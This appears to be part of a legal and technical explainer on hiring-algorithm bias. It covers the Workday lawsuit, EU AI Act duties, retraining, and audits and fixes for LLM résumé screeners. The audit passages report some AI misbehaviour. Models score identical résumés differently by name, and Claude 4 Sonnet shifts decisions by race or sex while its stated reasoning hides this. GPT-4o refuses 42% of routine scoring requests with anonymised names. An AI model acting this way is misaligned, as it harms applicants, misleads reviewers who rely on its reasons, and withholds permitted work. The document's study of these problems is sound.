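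- **June 2026.** She ruled that California law can cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she kept a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability.
- **July 2026.** She refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can.

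In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each employer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its software scored most of the people in the collective. The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

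These are strong objections to trying all the claims together, since the plaintiffs must identify a particular practice and show that it caused a gap. Workday also notes that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the features and from nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker, because most applications end that way. The plaintiffs cite testimony, relayed in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. The question is whether rejection rates differ by group, which individual stories cannot show.

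The case matters to mitigation because usually only the vendor can retrain the model. If vendors can be liable as agents, they have a direct reason to search for fairer versions and to keep the results. The plaintiffs have reason to put forward a retrained model mainly for their race, sex and disability claims. A fairer model matters less to the age claim because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend an age gap by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, and need not consider whether another method would have less impact.

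The disability claim also affects the choice of predictors. Unbroken employment, which widened the gap in the earlier résumé model, may exclude people who stopped work because of illness. An employer could lower both risks by removing it or giving it less weight, and could explain the change without mentioning race.

### The AI Act's duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a hiring system to examine its training, validation and testing data for "possible biases" that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The provider must pay special attention to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the summer's omnibus law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Breaches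 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

This is a duty to mitigate bias, which no US law in the table imposes, but it is not a duty to find the fairest model. It applies to data, sets no acceptable ratio and does not require the provider to compare alternatives. It also does not permit methods that equality law forbids, so a provider cannot meet it with separate cut-offs for men and women.

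EU and UK equality law come closer to requiring a search, because the employer must prove that its model is necessary. British public bodies must also consider equality when they adopt a system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty because it never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The vendor's refusal to reveal its training data did not excuse this failure. A council that buys a résumé screener would be wise to run its own bias test.

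### Monitoring and retraining

Hickman and colleagues point out that a deployed model may eventually need new training data as it becomes outdated. The gap between groups can also change, for instance if the employer starts advertising elsewhere and attracts different applicants.

Small samples make monitoring difficult. In the running example, a year's 1,000 applicants would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.66 for the true ratio. A monthly check of 100 applicants would give an interval of about 0.23 to 1.15, so a monthly figure could show a severe gap or none at all even if the model had not changed. An employer that adjusts the model after each bad month is reacting mostly to chance, and creates a record of repeated changes made for racial reasons. It should decide in advance how many applicants it needs before it checks.

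Routine retraining can widen the gap between groups without affecting accuracy, because equally accurate models can have different gaps. The developer should therefore run the old and new versions on the same people before switching. New training data also tend to cover only the people the old model let through, which is the feedback loop that worries EU lawmakers.

An employer might not control when its model changes, because vendors that host their software online can update it while a customer is in the middle of hiring. From January, Colorado will require vendors to notify employers of updates likely to have a material effect on the outputs, but only within a reasonable time, which may be after the change. An employer can protect itself with a contract that keeps the version fixed until a hiring round ends.

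Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that makes a substantial modification it did not plan for in its original assessment must assess the system again. It can avoid repeated assessments by describing its planned retraining at the start. An employer that substantially modifies a vendor's hiring system takes on the provider's duties.

### Switching models before the next round

US law gives an employer the most freedom to change its model between hiring rounds, when nobody has a score yet and no applicant can show that they lost a place because of the change. Neither the *Ricci* ruling nor the Buffalo ruling prohibits such changes. Goodman, in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, advises employers to assess the ethical risks of hiring software, test it for bias and adjust it before using it.

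If the employer in the running example finishes a round with a ratio of 0.51, it can use those results to search for a better model, check the model it chooses on a separate sample, and announce the new process when the next round opens. It still faces the dispute over motive, so the written minimum for validity matters here too.

### Switching in the middle of a round

The legal position changes once the employer has seen the scores. If it replaces the résumé model with the strongly penalised version and scores everyone again, at least 25 people from group A lose a place they had won under the old model, and the employer's records show who they are. After *Ricci*, applying the same new formula to everyone is not a complete defence.

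| When the employer switches | US risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|
| Before the round opens | Low, apart from the dispute over motive |
| After people apply, before scoring | Fairly low |
| After seeing scores and the group gap | High without strong evidence |
| After telling people that they passed | Highest |

Résumé applicants can't claim to have relied on the old process as much as the New Haven firefighters did, but the difference shrinks once the employer tells them they have advanced to the next stage.

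To switch for racial reasons at that point, the employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the old model would make it liable for disparate impact. The ratio of 0.51 is not enough, so three employers with the same gap could be in quite different positions, depending on what they know about validity and alternatives:

- One has a sound validation study and no tested alternative. It is in New Haven's position and should not switch.
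- One discovers that its model learned from ratings that nobody can explain, like those in *Albemarle*, and has no other evidence of validity. It has a reasonable case for switching.
- One has already tested another model on a fresh sample and found it equally valid with a much smaller gap. It has better evidence about the alternative than New Haven did.

The third employer's evidence comes from a search, which is one practical reason to search early. But a court may ask why the employer did not use the better model from the start, and may doubt that it faced liability for refusing an alternative that nobody had asked it to adopt.

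The Justice Department's June opinion makes switching mid-round even riskier, because the harder disparate impact claims are to win, the harder it is for an employer to show that it would have lost one. If courts adopted the opinion's presumption that tests are job-related, the second employer would have little justification left for switching.

An employer that finishes a hiring round with a doubtful model and keeps the results may also have to defend the model in court. In *Ricci*, the Court said that if New Haven used the exam results and Black firefighters then sued, the city could rely on the strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. The Second Circuit still let Michael Briscoe's suit over the exam's weighting go ahead.

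Some mid-round changes do not depend on race. If the interview software mistranscribes people with strong accents, an employer that fixes this is correcting a fault that makes scores wrong, and would do so whoever benefited. It should fix the transcripts for everyone and rescore every affected interview. Its records should show that it found the fault before it looked at the effect on group pass rates, or at least independently of that effect.

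The employer can also lower the single cut-off so that more applicants get an interview. The 248 people it has already selected keep their interviews, although they face more competition for the jobs.

European law has no equivalent of *Ricci*. A man who lost his place after the employer switched models during a hiring round would struggle to prove direct discrimination, because the new model scores men and women by the same rule. If the old model could not be justified, the employer can reply that continuing to use it would have been indirect discrimination against women. That defence is weaker if the old model was valid and the employer changed it only to select equal numbers of men and women, because *Abrahamsson* protects the better-qualified candidate.

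## How do the rules apply to large language models that screen applicants?

An employer can now screen résumés without building an assessment model. It prompts a large language model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, with the job advert and a résumé, and asks for a score or a yes or no. The developer trained the model on general text, then trained it further to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. The employer supplied no ground truth, so it has no records to reweigh and no loss function to change. If the model is closed, meaning customers can only send it text and read the reply, the employer controls little except the prompt. An employer using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal numbers, can also train it further or edit its calculations.

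The three families of methods therefore fit these models poorly. The legal starting point also differs, because a prompt often includes the applicant's name, and the model may respond to the race or sex that the name suggests.

### Audits with identical résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. That gap is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.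 Most newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

These averages don't show how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports tests of 29 models on 177 occupations in which each candidate's race, sex and disability were stated explicitly. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The adverse impact ratios are about 0.88, 0.93 and 0.94, so all three gaps would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

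Other audits found the opposite. In Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues' *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in wording. For instance, men were described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

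The direction of a gap therefore depends on the model, the task and the cues. Test design also affects the measured gap. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forcing a model to choose between two résumés can produce a false selection ratio of 0.39, just from the format and the order of the résumés. An employer cannot infer its own risk from published audits, so it has to test the model version and prompt it uses.

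### Is a gap between identical résumés lawful?

An employer can often argue that a gap between groups in an ordinary model's results reflects differences in qualifications, but not when two résumés that are identical except for the name get different answers. In Europe this is probably direct discrimination, which the applicant can establish without proving intent and the employer usually cannot justify. A gap in favour of women or Black applicants is no safer, because men and white applicants have the same protection.

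In the US, disparate treatment claims are difficult because the plaintiff must prove intent. No court has settled whether an employer acts "because of" race when a model it did not design scores applicants differently because of their names. An employer that audits the model, finds a racial gap and keeps using it would be easier to sue than one that did not know about the gap. Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* adds that a jury's view of AI matters less in disparate impact cases, which depend on statistics and expert testimony.

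Making the model ignore applicants' names is easier to defend than most mitigation methods, because it removes an advantage that nobody was entitled to. But it may not narrow the gap between groups of real applicants, whose qualifications differ. *PopResume* (2026), a dataset for testing résumé screeners, separates the part of a gap due to job-related qualifications from the part due to proxies for race or sex.

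Making a language model ignore names can widen the gap in pass rates between groups. Suppose a model would pass 30.9% of group A and 15.9% of group B on qualifications alone, as in the running example, but favours B's names and so passes 17.2% of B. The adverse impact ratio is 0.56. If the model ignores names, the ratio falls to 0.51. The employer could not lawfully keep the preference to protect its ratio, because it would be knowingly treating applicants differently by race.

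### Removing names and other cues

The simplest intervention is to delete names, pronouns and photographs from the résumé before the model processes it. This resembles pre-processing, but it changes the new applicant's data, not the training data. It is group-agnostic if the software applies the same deletions to everyone.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and deleting the name removed nearly all of that gap. This was almost inevitable, because the two versions were identical except for the name. When a placeholder replaced the name, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

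Résumés can reveal ethnicity and sex even without names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. Most versions listed languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of one ethnic group and sex. The models could identify both with high accuracy, and could identify ethnicity from language alone. They ranked Chinese and white men highest and Malay and Indian women among the lowest, although the job-related content was the same. Some hobbies may indicate skills, but the models also favored Chinese-associated résumés most often when only the language differed, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

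Résumés that applicants write with AI can also reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained detectable in German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers removed explicit references to it.

Deleting names is very likely lawful in the US and Europe, since it only hides the protected characteristic. Deleting languages or hobbies is closer to dropping a predictor, which is also among the safer methods. The employer should delete whole categories for everyone and keep anything the job requires. Software that deleted "women's chess club" but kept "men's rugby team" would treat the sexes differently.

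### Instructions in the prompt

Many employers tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The instructions kept gaps between groups close to zero in simple tests, where little changed except the candidate's apparent race or sex. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real prompt might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

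The gaps returned despite the instructions, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The race gap of the open-weight model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some single instructions. A 12-point gap fails the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's interview rate is below 60%. Three leading commercial models had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

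For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who reads the model's reasons may therefore approve a biased decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

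Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested an instruction to disregard the applicant's name and sex. The gap shrank only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be chance. Such an instruction is group-agnostic and lawful in both the US and Europe, but it is weak evidence that the employer prevented discrimination.

Instructing the model to favour women or Black applicants is very likely disparate treatment in the US. Even if the employer never records race or sex, the model can infer them from names, so an applicant's group affects the result at the moment of scoring. The saved prompt would be written proof of intent, and if the screener counts as a test, the ban on subgroup norming applies as well. In the EU and UK, the problem is that the preference would be automatic, with no individual assessment that could override it. Telling the model to prefer women only when candidates are tied would still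 be unlawful in the US. A European employer would do better to leave ties to a recruiter.

Deleting names does not make a pro-diversity instruction safe, because the model could still infer an applicant's group from hobbies or colleges. It would then rate applicants higher if their résumés look typical of the favoured group.

General diversity statements are harder to classify. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, gave six small open-weight models pairs of adverts for the same job and stated each candidate's race. When the advert used inclusive wording, such as a welcome to under-represented groups, white candidates averaged 7.16 out of 10, while the other groups averaged 8.26 to 8.45. Wording about "cultural fit" and tradition lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity phrases from a company description and found that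 the gaps stayed about the same size. They signalled race less openly and used larger models, which may explain the difference. An equal-opportunity statement is lawful in an advert, but an employer has little reason to include it in the text that the model uses to score people.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, so it is an in-processing method. An employer could train the model on the same résumé under many names, with the same correct answer each time. This requires an open-weight model or a developer that offers fine-tuning to customers.

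There is little evidence from hiring. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses adversarial debiasing to suppress information about gender in embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts a CV. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) fine-tunes a model to rewrite job adverts, which affects who applies rather than who passes screening. The average impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.81 for men and barely changed for women, but the rewriting occasionally introduced errors, such as replacing one company's name with another's.

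The clearest evidence that further training can change group gaps comes from developers' own post-training. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew two and a half times. The models also became much more responsive to qualifications. In the safety examples from one developer's published post-training data, text advocating equality was 34% rarer for disabled people than for women or men as a group. This may help explain the disability penalty, though the data came from only one family of models. An employer that fine-tunes on names alone could likewise miss gaps by disability and age.

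Training a model to give the same answer regardless of an applicant's name is probably lawful in both the US and Europe, because it aims at equal treatment. Training it until groups pass at equal rates raises the same problems as a heavy fairness penalty. In the US, its legality depends on the unresolved dispute over motive. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) describes Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson's November reply to the Office of Legal Counsel in that dispute. In Europe, training for equal pass rates is of doubtful legality unless the employer can show that the original scores were biased.

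### Editing the model's internal representations

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to ideas such as sex or race. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns and neutralised them as follows:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios involving Black and white people, and men and women, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
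2. They took the difference between the two groups' averages, rescaled it and treated it as a direction, u, along which the model represents race or sex.
3. They measured where each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to that midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. If white names average 6 on the race direction and Black names average 2, the midpoint is 4, so the method sets every activation to 4 on that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

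The edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and typically below 1, in four open-weight models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white college, although the researchers had derived the direction from other data. An earlier attempt, in Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), roughly halved the bias in smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

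The side effects varied between models. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points where the model had not been biased. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and most lacked full job descriptions. They do not establish that the method works for age or disability, where clues to a candidate's age or disability may overlap with real experience.

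Editing a model's internal signals also addresses a weakness of testing only its outputs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence hiring rates differed by race and gender even when the decisions did not directly show it. Such a difference might later affect decisions under another prompt.

The method is intra-processing because it changes the calculation inside a finished model. It is also group-agnostic, because the same formula applies to every résumé and nobody enters the applicant's race or sex. The size of the adjustment does depend on how strongly a résumé suggests one group, so an opponent could object that the edit treats people differently by inferred race. But the edit moves every résumé to the same point on the race direction, whereas separate cut-offs hold each group to a different standard.

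### US and European verdicts

No court has ruled on any of these interventions in hiring. The verdicts below apply the general rules on unequal treatment.

| Intervention | Group-specific? | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting names and other cues for everyone | No | Very likely lawful | Very likely lawful |
| Instruction to ignore race and sex | No | Lawful, but unreliable | Lawful, but unreliable |
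| Instruction to favour a group | Yes, if the model can identify its members | Very likely unlawful | Very likely unlawful |
| Fine-tuning to ignore names | No | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Fine-tuning for equal pass rates | No | Uncertain | Doubtful unless the original scores were biased |
| Internal edit that neutralises race and sex | No | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

An employer that uses the internal edit has a good answer even to the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about motive. The edit is meant to stop race from affecting the decision, and in Karvonen and Marks's tests it removed an advantage for Black candidates. The answer would be weaker if the employer applied the edit only when the model disadvantaged one group.

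The method also has an advantage under European data protection law, because the researchers found the race direction using invented people. An employer that did the same would not need data on applicants' ethnicity to build the edit, and would struggle to argue that such data were strictly necessary for that step. The employer might still need them to check the results among real applicants.

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that adapts a general-purpose system for hiring can become its provider and take on a provider's duties from December 2027. It is unclear how such an employer could examine training data that the developer has never published. A customer of a closed model cannot edit the model's internals either, so it must rely on the developer or on a vendor, which may itself be liable as the employer's agent.
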